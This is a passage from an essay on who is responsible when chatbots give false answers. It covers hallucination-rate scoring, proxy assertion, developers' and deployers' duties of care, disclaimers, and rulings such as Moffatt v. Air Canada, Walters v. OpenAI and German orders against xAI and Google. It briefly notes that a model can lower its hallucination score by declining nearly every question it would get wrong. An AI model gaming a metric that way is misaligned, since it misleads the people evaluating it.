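Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. This differs from the share of the model's answers that are false. Fable 5.1's figures, for example, imply a rate of about 69%, although only about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The lowest rate in the November standings was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

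This way of counting can penalise a model for improving. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 250 wrongly, and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is 250 out of 300, or 83%. If it then correctly answers ten of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 250 out of 290, or 86%, although it has made no new mistakes. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it would get wrong. In the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

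### True answers that aren't knowledge

Even a well-designed score measures whether answers are correct, not whether the model knows them. Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 only once, so a model that guesses correctly gets the same point as one that would have been right every time. Penalties discourage guessing, but they don't identify correct guesses. Asking each question several times would expose some of them, but not a guess that a model repeats consistently.

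The scores also don't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. A chatbot that repeats a misprint from an official page loses as many points as one that invents a date, although the first fault lies in the university's records and the second in the chatbot. If a test marks only the final answer, a chatbot gains no points by warning users that it is unsure, unless the warning is strong enough to count as abstaining.

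The answer key may be wrong too. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions have errors, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. At t = 0.75, a perfect model marked wrong on all of these would score 97 − 9 = 88 instead of 100. As models become more accurate, such errors account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

These tests also don't measure what the university's chatbot mostly has to do. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall from training, but Ines's question depended on whether the chatbot had the right document, used it, and detected when it was missing. A model that recalls many facts about law may still invent a deadline, so the university would learn more from a test on its own grants, with some of the pages removed.

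The most serious problem comes from the lottery argument for the knowledge norm, which holds that a very high probability of being right isn't enough for a flat assertion. A rule that permits assertion whenever a score passes a threshold treats high probability as enough. For any threshold t below 1, the chance that a given ticket will lose exceeds t if the lottery is large enough. So no such threshold makes the score a test for knowledge, at least for people who share the intuition about lotteries.

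The same thing can happen with grants. Suppose 1 in 50 applicants gets the travel grant, and Ines asks the chatbot about her application before the panel has met. "You did not get the grant" has a 98% chance of turning out right. Even at t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, its expected score is 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8. "The panel hasn't decided yet" is a much better answer, but a grader expecting a yes or no would record it as an abstention and give it 0.

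## If the machine has no duty, what do developers, deployers and users owe?

Even if the university's chatbot had no duty to know when the travel grant closed, somebody else may have failed Ines. Perhaps the university was speaking to her through the chatbot and broke a speaker's duty to know. Or perhaps nobody was speaking to her, but the people who built and ran the chatbot owed her a better one. These possibilities have different consequences, because a speaker is responsible for each thing she says and a maker for how carefully she made something.

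### Speaking through a machine

People often act through others. A landlord may sell his property through an estate agent, and a jury may announce its verdict through a foreperson (Garcia-Godinez 2026, *Proxy Responsibility*). In a proxy assertion, one party, the principal, asserts something through the words of another.

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied this idea to machines. His main example is software that gives driving directions. If someone asks Google Maps for directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, the result may be a text no human has ever considered, so Nickel thinks it makes sense to call the software its author. But he finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for what it asserts or promises.

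He compares the software to a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy wholewheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her, and she has to speak well enough to buy it. But if someone asks why they bought wholewheat flour, the question is for Bart. Similarly, a machine can supply the words while a person or company makes the assertion.

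The arrangement has to be clear, however. Nickel imagines a company whose automated system sells airline tickets at old prices because it missed a recent increase. The company might claim that the sales aren't binding because they don't reflect its intentions, in effect denying that anyone is responsible for the system's output. Nickel expects legal and institutional norms to partly settle whom a computer speaks for.

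In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) explain how an organisation could assert something that none of its members has thought about. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even if no official has heard of her. A tax collector who writes to her puts this commitment into words on the state's behalf.

A machine could speak on behalf of an organisation. Green and Michel describe an automated system, Traffic I, that photographs speeding cars and sends letters to their drivers. One letter states that the driver was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit was 80 and owes 50 euros. They doubt that Traffic I itself asserts this, because it has too little autonomy. They then imagine police robots that stop drivers, ask about their circumstances and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. These robots would perform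 speech acts on behalf of the police department, as long as they kept within its commitments.

A proxy's authority more plausibly covers a kind of statement, accurate or not, than only the statements that match the institution's existing commitments. The university put the chatbot on its website to answer questions like Ines's, so on this view the university told her that the deadline was 15 March. The university might argue that the chatbot wasn't speaking for it, because it was committed to a deadline of 1 March. But then it could disown every mistake and still take credit for every correct answer. Green and Michel don't seem to intend this, since they say that a tax official who manipulates the figures has lied on behalf of the state.

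The knowledge norm then binds the university, and the university broke it, because nobody can know a false date. But if the chatbot had guessed the right date, the university would have complied. Its grants office sets the deadline, so the university would have known what it asserted. The answer would still have been defective, because a guess is not fit to give Ines knowledge. So the university needs a duty concerning how its chatbot arrives at answers, in addition to the duty to know what it asserts through a proxy.

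### Chatbots that speak for nobody in particular

It is harder to find a principal for a general chatbot. If someone asks one about the causes of a medieval war, the developer probably has no position. *Chatting with Bots* cites Freiman's observation that algorithms generate such answers without direct human involvement. When a recording says "Please mind the gap" or a phone reads out a text from your brother, it is obvious who is speaking. Williams and Bayne add that the police example works because the department has endorsed its system's outputs in advance, and that few users of general chatbots deal with an organisation that has done this.

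Butlin and Viebahn raise a problem that applies even to the police department. A proxy that just reads out the principal's script is a conduit, and only the principal asserts anything. But they argue that a proxy who is free to interpret the principal's views, as an experienced spokesperson is, makes its own assertions about what the principal believes. Others can then sanction the proxy for getting those views wrong. Williams and Bayne turn this into a dilemma for the proxy view. If chatbots are conduits, the view leaves out how much more they do than a recording. If they are like spokespeople, its defenders have to show that chatbots have the understanding, attitudes and relation to norms that the view was supposed to do without.

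Arora's version of the proxy view (2024) seems to accept that chatbots are conduits. Williams and Bayne point out that the view also counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. That is a problem for explaining what is special about chatbots, but not for working out who owes Ines something. If a station's talking clock is ten minutes slow, it is quite natural to say that the railway told passengers the wrong time.

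A conduit can carry content that nobody has written in advance. People can commit themselves to content they haven't seen, as when someone signs a blank cheque and lets a friend fill in the amount. The university could commit itself in the same way to its chatbot's outputs about deadlines. This avoids the dilemma for official chatbots, because the chatbot doesn't need to interpret the university's beliefs. It doesn't avoid it for general chatbots, whose developers have made no such commitment.

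Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, gives a further reason to think that developers aren't the speakers. He imagines an advanced version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that learns from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, because she was dealing with Amazon. If Alexa tells her that the sun is shining and it isn't, complaining to Amazon seems inappropriate. If such errors continued after Alexa should have learned, Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but not for each remark about the weather.

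This seems right about developers, and it suggests a limit to the speaker's route. That route works where someone has adopted the chatbot's statements as their own, as a deployer does when it uses a chatbot as its information desk. Courts have begun to treat deployers this way. *Liability for AI* (Eckert 2026) reports a German order, not yet final, against a clinic whose chatbot made false statements about its doctors.

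A user can also be the principal. *AI assertion* allows that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. Suppose Ines asks a chatbot to write an email to her supervisor and sends it without reading it. If the email says that she has finished her literature review, she has told her supervisor so, and her not knowing what it said would be no defence.

### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, look for a human speaker even where nobody has adopted a machine's words. They rely on Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking responsibility for justifying it to others. They argue that machines can't assert or testify because they can't be responsible for anything. On their view, a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human vouches for the machine.

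Sparrow and Flenady compare the output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" at red things. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. But the listener has to make that inference, whereas a person who says "That is red" makes a claim that she will defend. Sparrow and Flenady suggest that we overlook this difference because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machines we rely on. When we trust a thermometer from a chemist's, we are also trusting the people who made and tested it.

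The argument partly depends on what it means to vouch for a machine. Someone can vouch for a chatbot by saying that it is reliable about a certain subject, even though nobody can sensibly vouch for each of its answers in advance. Such a claim of reliability is an ordinary human assertion, and the knowledge norm applies to it. If the university tells students "Our chatbot can answer your questions about grants", it should know that this is true.

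A person can then meet the norm. The university has to know how well the chatbot answers questions about grant deadlines, but it doesn't have to know the deadline of every grant a student might ask about. Sparrow and Flenady say that someone who vouches for a machine usually needs some way to tell whether it is working properly. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgement and has watched the machine work reliably over time, even if she can't explain how it works.

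They also warn against forcing the role on people. Suppose the university makes the front-desk clerk "responsible" for the chatbot's answers but gives him neither the time nor the documents to check them. When Ines complains, he can only tell her that the answer came from the chatbot. Blaming him would be unfair, because he never vouched for the chatbot and wasn't in a position to do so. The manager who decided to put the chatbot on the website is a better candidate for blame.

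I don't think we have to accept that a machine's output is worthless unless someone vouches for it. Someone who finds an old thermometer on a beach can test it in melting ice and learn from its readings, even though nobody has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she has taken responsibility for it herself. That may be true of what she then tells others, but it doesn't show that the readings gave her no evidence.

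### From a good chatbot to a careful maker

The maker's route doesn't require anyone to have asserted anything. It extends Sellars's point that the duty to mend defective chimes belongs to their caretaker. For Ines's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. A university's information chatbot ought not to invent deadlines.
2. If a thing ought to work in a certain way, and people are entitled to rely on it, then those who make or run it ought to take reasonable care that it does.
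3. So those who make or run the university's chatbot ought to take reasonable care that it doesn't invent deadlines.

Step 1 is only a standard for grading chatbots, so the duty has to come from step 2. The condition about reliance is essential. A lockpick ought to open locks quietly, but its maker has no duty to burglars to make one that does. A student who builds a chatbot for her own amusement owes nobody accurate answers until she invites other people to depend on it. The university invited Ines to depend on its chatbot by offering it as a source of information.

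The conclusion leaves open who has to do what. The developer trained a model that invents dates, and the university deployed it without a page about the travel grant. Ines would probably have been fine if either had done better, so each can blame the other. But one party's failure doesn't reduce the other's duty of care. A garage that fits faulty brakes is just as careless if the driver speeds. Each party's duties depend on what it can do and what it can reasonably expect the other to do.

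| Duty | Who can carry it out | What it would have meant for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Have evidence of reliability | The developer for the model in general, the university for its own subjects | Someone asks the chatbot about every grant before students do, including those without a page |
| Make it abstain | The developer through training, the university through its instructions | The chatbot says that it can't find a date |
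| Warn | Whoever knows about a weakness | A notice beside the answer says that no official page supports it |
| Correct | The university, and the developer if the fault is in the model | The university adds the page and contacts students who received the wrong date |

The duty to correct can begin even if nobody has been careless. If the university learns on 20 February that its chatbot is giving out the wrong deadline and does nothing until April, it has wronged Ines, however thoroughly it tested the chatbot beforehand.

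None of these duties requires the maker to know each answer in advance. That would be impossible, because people want chatbots to answer questions nobody has prepared for. A maker could meet such a requirement only if nobody used the chatbot, so it would amount to a duty not to build one.

It is harder to say how much care is reasonable, because care costs money and also means that users miss out on some correct answers. The university could have taken care at little expense, since its own staff set the deadlines and someone could have checked the list of grants in an afternoon. A developer can't do the same for every institution that might use its model, so it seems fairer to expect the developer to make the model good at recognising when a document is missing.

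### Ten thousand false answers a day

Suppose a general chatbot gives a million answers a day and 1% of them are false. Those 10,000 answers are defective, and if the developer is the speaker, it breaks the knowledge norm at least that many times a day. The developer can't easily plead ignorance, because it knows that thousands of the answers will be false, though it doesn't know which ones. Kelp and Simion's ignorant Uno player, by contrast, doesn't know that she is breaking a rule at all.

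If the developer is only the maker, it may not have breached any duty, for example if it tested the chatbot well, trained it to abstain, told users about the remaining errors, and had no affordable way to reduce them. Each false answer is still bad, but counting them doesn't show whether the developer did wrong. A hospital that treats a million patients will also make some wrong diagnoses, and we judge it by whether its procedures were good enough.

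However, a developer may still breach its duty when the average error rate is only 1%. Suppose 20,000 of the million answers concern deadlines and 3,000 of these are false. The chatbot then gets 15% of deadlines wrong, but only about 0.7% of everything else. A developer that knew this and still advertised the chatbot as a way to keep track of deadlines would be at fault.

Whether the developer could have done better also matters. Suppose it could make the chatbot decline 26,000 of its least certain answers each day, 6,000 of them false and 20,000 true. The number of false answers would fall from 10,000 to 4,000, but 20,000 people would lose a correct answer. The change is worth making if a false answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a true one does good. That ratio corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.77 in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. For film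 trivia, the developer might reasonably leave the chatbot alone. For grant deadlines, it ought to make the change, because someone given a wrong date can miss out on a grant, while someone told "I can't find the date" can phone to ask.

This calculation adds up harms and benefits across users, which suits a developer who deals with many cases better than it suits Ines, who has only one application. *Risk imposition by artificial agents* discusses the similar question of whether designers should make artificial agents neutral about risk. It connects this question to what it calls the Moral Proxy Problem, which is that it is often unclear whether such an agent acts for its user or for the people who design, distribute or regulate it. If the chatbot acts for Ines, it should probably be more cautious about her deadline than the total across users would justify.

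### Judging falsehoods by negligence

*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to combine a standard for outputs with an idea of care. It proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that contemporary AI systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It also suggested creating institutions to assess systems before and after release, and explicitly training systems to be truthful.

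The proposal improves on a plain ban on falsehoods because it doesn't require anyone to show that a machine intended to deceive, and because it becomes stricter as technology improves. The date the chatbot gave Ines would count as negligent if comparable systems could detect that no document supported it. If the chatbot had repeated a misprint from an official page, its answer would be false but probably not negligent.

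Strictly speaking, though, a sentence can't be negligent. A falsehood that current methods could have prevented is good evidence, but not proof, that someone took too little care. A small charity might run a two-year-old model because it can't afford a newer one. Its false answers could count as negligent by the standard of contemporary systems even though the charity took as much care as anyone could ask, especially if it told people about the model's limits.

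Evans and colleagues worried that political interests might capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship. The danger is greater for contested subjects than for grant deadlines, which anyone can check on an official page.

Developers now do much of the training and testing that the paper called for. But widely used tests treat all wrong answers alike, so the idea of negligence has had less effect on how people measure models than the simpler idea of accuracy. The philosophers Williams and Bayne also cite the paper in their case for taking chatbot assertion seriously.

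### What developers say they aim for

Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI prefers that a model express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently state something that may be wrong. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

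Neither document adopts the knowledge norm. Anthropic's rule about sincere assertion is a belief norm with an added calibration requirement, so a well-supported false assertion could comply with it. OpenAI's preference is closer to the standard that confidence should match the evidence. Both would count against the flat answer Ines received, because nothing supported it.

These documents are worded as instructions to a model, but only the company can be held to them. If a company publishes such aims and then trains its models to guess, people can fairly criticise it. The aims don't guarantee any user that a particular answer will be true, however, since a company could keep to them and still produce the 10,000 false answers.

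System cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of new models, are closer to evidence of reliability. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025), for example, reported that the share of factual claims with errors was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for the older o3. This comparison shows progress but doesn't commit the company to a maximum error rate. Nor can the university learn from it how the model will handle missing grant pages. A deployer who relies only on the developer's general figures therefore hasn't met its own obligation.

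### What a disclaimer can do

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Such a notice affects both routes to responsibility, because it may show that the company isn't vouching for everything the chatbot says, and it may fulfil part of the maker's duty to warn.

A disclaimer can't do either job completely. If the university offers the chatbot as the place to ask about grants but says in small print that nobody should rely on it, the small print conflicts with the offer. Together they resemble a Moorean absurdity such as "The deadline is 15 March, but we don't know that it is." A speaker can withdraw an assertion by adding such a clause, but then it is unclear why she made it.

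A general notice also gives users too little information. It applies equally to the answer taken from an official page and the answer with no source, so Ines can't use it to decide which one to check. The chatbot saves her no time if she checks every answer against the official page, and the notice has made no difference if she checks none. A warning on the one unsupported answer would have been far more useful, and the university could have arranged for one.

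Disclaimers shift some responsibility to users who can easily check the output and have been told what to look for. A translator who uses a chatbot for first drafts, knowing that it often mishandles legal terms, can hardly complain when it mishandles one. But a warning doesn't excuse a developer from fixing a fault that it could easily fix, just as a warning sign doesn't excuse a shop that leaves its stairs broken for years.

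### What users owe

Ines had a practical reason to check the deadline, since she would bear the loss, but it is less clear that she owed it to anyone to check. If she was acting only for herself, checking was mostly a matter of prudence, although a careless user may have a weaker claim against the university. How careless she was depends on what the university led her to expect, and a student who uses the official information service is not obviously careless.

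Her position changes if she repeats the answer, for example by telling her friend Tomas, "The deadline for the travel grant is 15 March." She has made an ordinary assertion, and the knowledge norm applies to her as it does to the clerk. Sparrow and Flenady say that someone who forms and asserts beliefs on the basis of a machine's outputs is responsible for doing so. They draw on John McDowell's distinction between justifying a claim and excusing oneself for making it. If Tomas asks how she knows and she replies that the chatbot said so, she may be offering an excuse rather than a reason to believe the claim. To justify it, she would have to say why the chatbot is reliable about grants.

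She could instead say, "The chatbot says it's 15 March, but I haven't checked." She knows that this is true, so it's an easy way for users to comply with the norm. Tomas also learns where the date came from and can decide for himself what to do. When people drop the words "the chatbot says", a machine's guess starts to look like something a person has found out.

More people depend on some users than on others. A student adviser who copies the date into a newsletter for 2,000 students should open the official page first, because one minute of her time protects all of them. If she doesn't, she is also at fault, though the university and the developer are no less at fault for the chatbot's error.

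### When nobody seems responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", where people look for someone to hold responsible and nobody qualifies. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes his example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could predict or control what it did. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for this event. He adds that it might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual, but he calls this a different point.

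Someone can be responsible for an output they didn't control if they could have foreseen that kind of error, and for chatbots, foreseeability may matter more than control. The university couldn't predict that the chatbot would say "15 March", but it could predict that a language model without a page to draw on would sometimes make up a date. Similarly, a dog owner who knows that her dog bites ought to keep it on a lead, even if she can't predict whom it will bite. Many supposed gaps in responsibility disappear once we ask about the kind of error rather than the exact words.

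Matthias also notes that there may have been no safer system to choose. That would be a good defence for a developer that had tried every known method, but the university could have set the chatbot to refer students to the grants office whenever it had no page to answer from.

In some remaining cases, the chatbot gave a false answer even though everyone took reasonable care. Daniel Tigard and Sebastian Köhler, among others, reply that such cases are accidents. We don't expect to find someone to blame whenever things go wrong, so finding no one doesn't mean there is a gap in responsibility.

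Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech. If a chatbot tells someone that a film starts at 8 pm, we can make sense of this as a statement only by supposing that somebody is committed to its truth. In many cases he finds no person or company with that commitment, and a chatbot doesn't seem capable of it. So he thinks we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. He prefers to broaden it, because denying that they speak would leave us with no language to describe what they do.

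His argument shows that the search for a responsible speaker can fail, but the choice he offers is too narrow. We already have ways to describe words that nobody vouches for. If vandals turn a signpost round, it points walkers the wrong way, although no one with authority over the path has told them anything. We can say that the sign is wrong, that the council should have inspected it sooner, or that the council couldn't have known. We can describe a chatbot's answer in the same terms without inventing a responsible speaker.

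Broadening responsibility might also do harm. If people accepted that the chatbot itself was responsible for telling Ines the wrong date, the university would have another way to disown the answer, as the ticket company disowned its prices. Ines would be no better off, because a chatbot can't give her the grant.

The university can help her even if it took every reasonable precaution. It could accept her late application, since relying on its own information service made her miss the deadline. People often owe something to those they harm by accident. For example, someone who breaks a neighbour's window despite being careful should still offer to pay for it. So the absence of blame doesn't settle who should bear the consequences of a false answer.

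## How have courts and lawmakers assigned fault for false chatbot statements?

People who lose money or their reputation because of a chatbot's false statement can sue for compensation. Two of the usual grounds for such a claim differ roughly as evaluative norms differ from prescriptive ones. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. Under negligence, the court asks whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. If a kettle's handle comes off and its owner is scalded, the owner could claim under strict liability that the kettle was defective, or under negligence that the company was careless in designing or testing it.

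The parallel isn't exact. Calling a kettle defective only evaluates it, but strict liability adds a duty to pay, which only a person or organisation can owe. The evaluation may also depend on what the manufacturer could have done, since many American courts count a design as defective only if there was a reasonable, safer alternative. Negligence also differs slightly from blameworthiness. Courts compare people with a reasonably competent person, so a learner driver who does his best can be negligent even though his friends would excuse him.

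Chatbots usually cause harm through statements, whereas product liability mainly concerns things that injure people or damage their property. Most people who have sued over a chatbot's falsehoods have instead relied on the law about false statements, which also requires the court to decide who is responsible for the words.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The case most like Ines's is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.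 The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with that policy.

The tribunal treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The rule therefore includes a standard for the statement, which must be accurate, and one for the company, which must take reasonable care. Breaching only one of these standards does not make the company liable.

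Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called that a remarkable submission. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

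It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (The tribunal's arithmetic contains two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. It may not have been a language model, since Moffatt asked the question 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In practice, the result came close to strict liability, because the statement was false and the airline offered no evidence of care. A company that could show careful testing might do better. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

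Ines could make a similar claim against the university, but she would face two difficulties. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and a court might see a university's relationship with a student differently. Her loss is also harder to measure than Moffatt's, which could be calculated by comparing the fares they paid with the reduced fares. Ines lost a chance at a grant that the panel might have refused her anyway.

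### Disclaimers and fault in Georgia

Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a defamation case against OpenAI in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. A journalist, Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's order in *Walters v. OpenAI* at length.

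Riehl had good reason to doubt this. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT had at first replied that it couldn't open the link he gave it. The version he used also had a cutoff date before the lawsuit. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

The court decided for OpenAI without a trial. It gave three independent reasons (Tedone, 2026, *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*). One was that the output had no defamatory meaning. The test in Georgia law is whether someone could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the person (Loeb & Loeb, 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*). The court applied the test to a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. It held that such a reader wouldn't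 have believed the accusation without checking it.

Walters had argued that disclaimers shouldn't have this effect. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison has some force, since the gossip's sentence resembles Moore's absurd one and her neighbours may remember the accusation but forget the disclaimer. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone defeated every claim, bringing such cases would be pointless.

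But the court considered the warnings together with everything else Riehl knew, including that his version of ChatGPT was older than the lawsuit. A student who had never seen a chatbot make a mistake, and who had only a line of small print to warn her, would have less reason to disbelieve it. So the ruling supports only disclaimers that work on the particular reader.

The court also ruled against Walters because he hadn't shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every error however much care it took. Walters could have tried to show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of this.

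Because he was a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", which in American law means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were industry-leading, and Walters didn't rebut this. Goldman sees a danger in judging OpenAI by its industry's standard, because the company is large enough to set that standard. A fault that all the large developers shared, such as training models to guess, might then never count as negligence.

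The third reason was that Walters could not claim damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he hadn't requested a retraction, which was a requirement for punitive damages.

Nobody disputed that the output was false, but that alone was not enough for Walters to win. Under this ruling, defamation law places obligations on publishers, and a false statement is only the starting point for a claim. The think tank AEI says Walters would have had a better chance against a newspaper that printed the accusation, and argues that this gives journalists a reason to verify what chatbots tell them.

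### German orders against Grok and Google

German courts have been stricter, partly because plaintiffs there asked for injunctions, which order a defendant to stop making a statement. Under German law, such an order doesn't require fault.

On 6 August 2025, the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact and attributed a high share of its money to federal funds. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. In an interim order of 23 September, Hamburg's regional court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

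The court held the company responsible for the post even though an AI had written it, because the company ran the account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there. The court reasoned that users wouldn't discount the claim because it came from an AI. If anything, they would give it more weight, because Grok described its own statements as based on facts.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave much fuller reasons in its judgment against Google on 28 May 2026. In January, someone had searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, began with a yes. The summary then included claims that the publisher had a reputation for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. One of the sources,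 a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publisher.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also have compared the overview with its sources, but hadn't done so even after the publisher complained.

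Google also argued that users know they can't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally free the person who made it from liability. The overview was a complete answer with no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to treat every overview as unreliable and read all the links.

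This leaves some room for a defence based on prominent warnings, since the overview had none. But the Munich and Georgia courts were answering different questions. Walters sought damages in Georgia for an accusation that its only known reader disbelieved, while the publisher in Munich mainly wanted Google to stop showing an overview that anyone might have seen.

Both German courts also required the operator to prove those of its claims that could damage a reputation. xAI submitted nothing to support its claim about Campact, so the Hamburg court treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the case. Google pointed to customer reviews, but LG München I held that complaints by unknown users didn't establish the facts. The Munich court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a debt-collection company, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google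 and the publisher hadn't shown that it was false.

For damaging claims, the rule works rather like the challenge "How do you know?" An operator that can't answer has to stop making the claim, even if it happens to be true. This standard is closer to inspectable warrant than to pure truth. A court applying it evaluates the output and binds the operator, whether or not the operator was at fault. Fault matters later, because German courts can impose a fine for breaching an injunction only if the breach was someone's fault.

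Neither case settles the law. Hamburg's order was provisional, and Google plans to appeal the Munich decision, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026). However, Vetrugno finds in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that courts in Frankfurt and Hamm have reached similar conclusions through competition law, and that the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A ruling from that court would carry more weight than the lower courts' agreement.

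### American suits against Google and Meta

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim of harm than Walters had. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* quotes an AI answer that said the state's attorney general had sued solar lenders "including Wolf River Electric" over hidden fees. He hadn't sued Wolf River. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the company blames such answers for lost contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

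By July 2025 Google had moved the case to federal court, according to *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (Mealey's, 2025). In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota sent what appears to be the same case back to state court because Google had moved it too late. The ruling did not decide whether Google was at fault. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026), which covers the ruling, also reports that the company suing Google had claimed over $24 million in a letter to it.

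The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He and Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on the claim. In October he brought a similar suit against Google.

Even countries with closely related laws may reach different results. Wills compares English and Canadian libel law and warns that small differences between old decisions may have significant consequences if courts apply them to text from language models.

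### Is a false answer a defective product?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer has to compensate people for harm the defect causes, even if it took reasonable care. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A disclaimer can't exclude this liability, but warnings may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

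The directive thus sets a standard for the product and makes its manufacturer responsible for meeting it. But it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals, which explain how to read the rules, say that purely economic loss isn't enough. Damage to reputation isn't on the list either. So the directive wouldn't help Ines, Moffatt or Campact.

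False information that leads to an injury is a harder case. According to the recitals, information isn't a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice wasn't a defective product. A column had told readers to apply grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and leave it on for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

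If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that only the information was faulty. The injured user could reply that software, unlike a newspaper column, is itself the product, and that a system that tends to invent dangerous instructions is unsafe. The directive's text doesn't settle which argument is right, but the user's seems stronger where testing shows a general tendency to invent medical advice than where the system accurately repeated a mistake in a reputable source.

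### Accurate data about people

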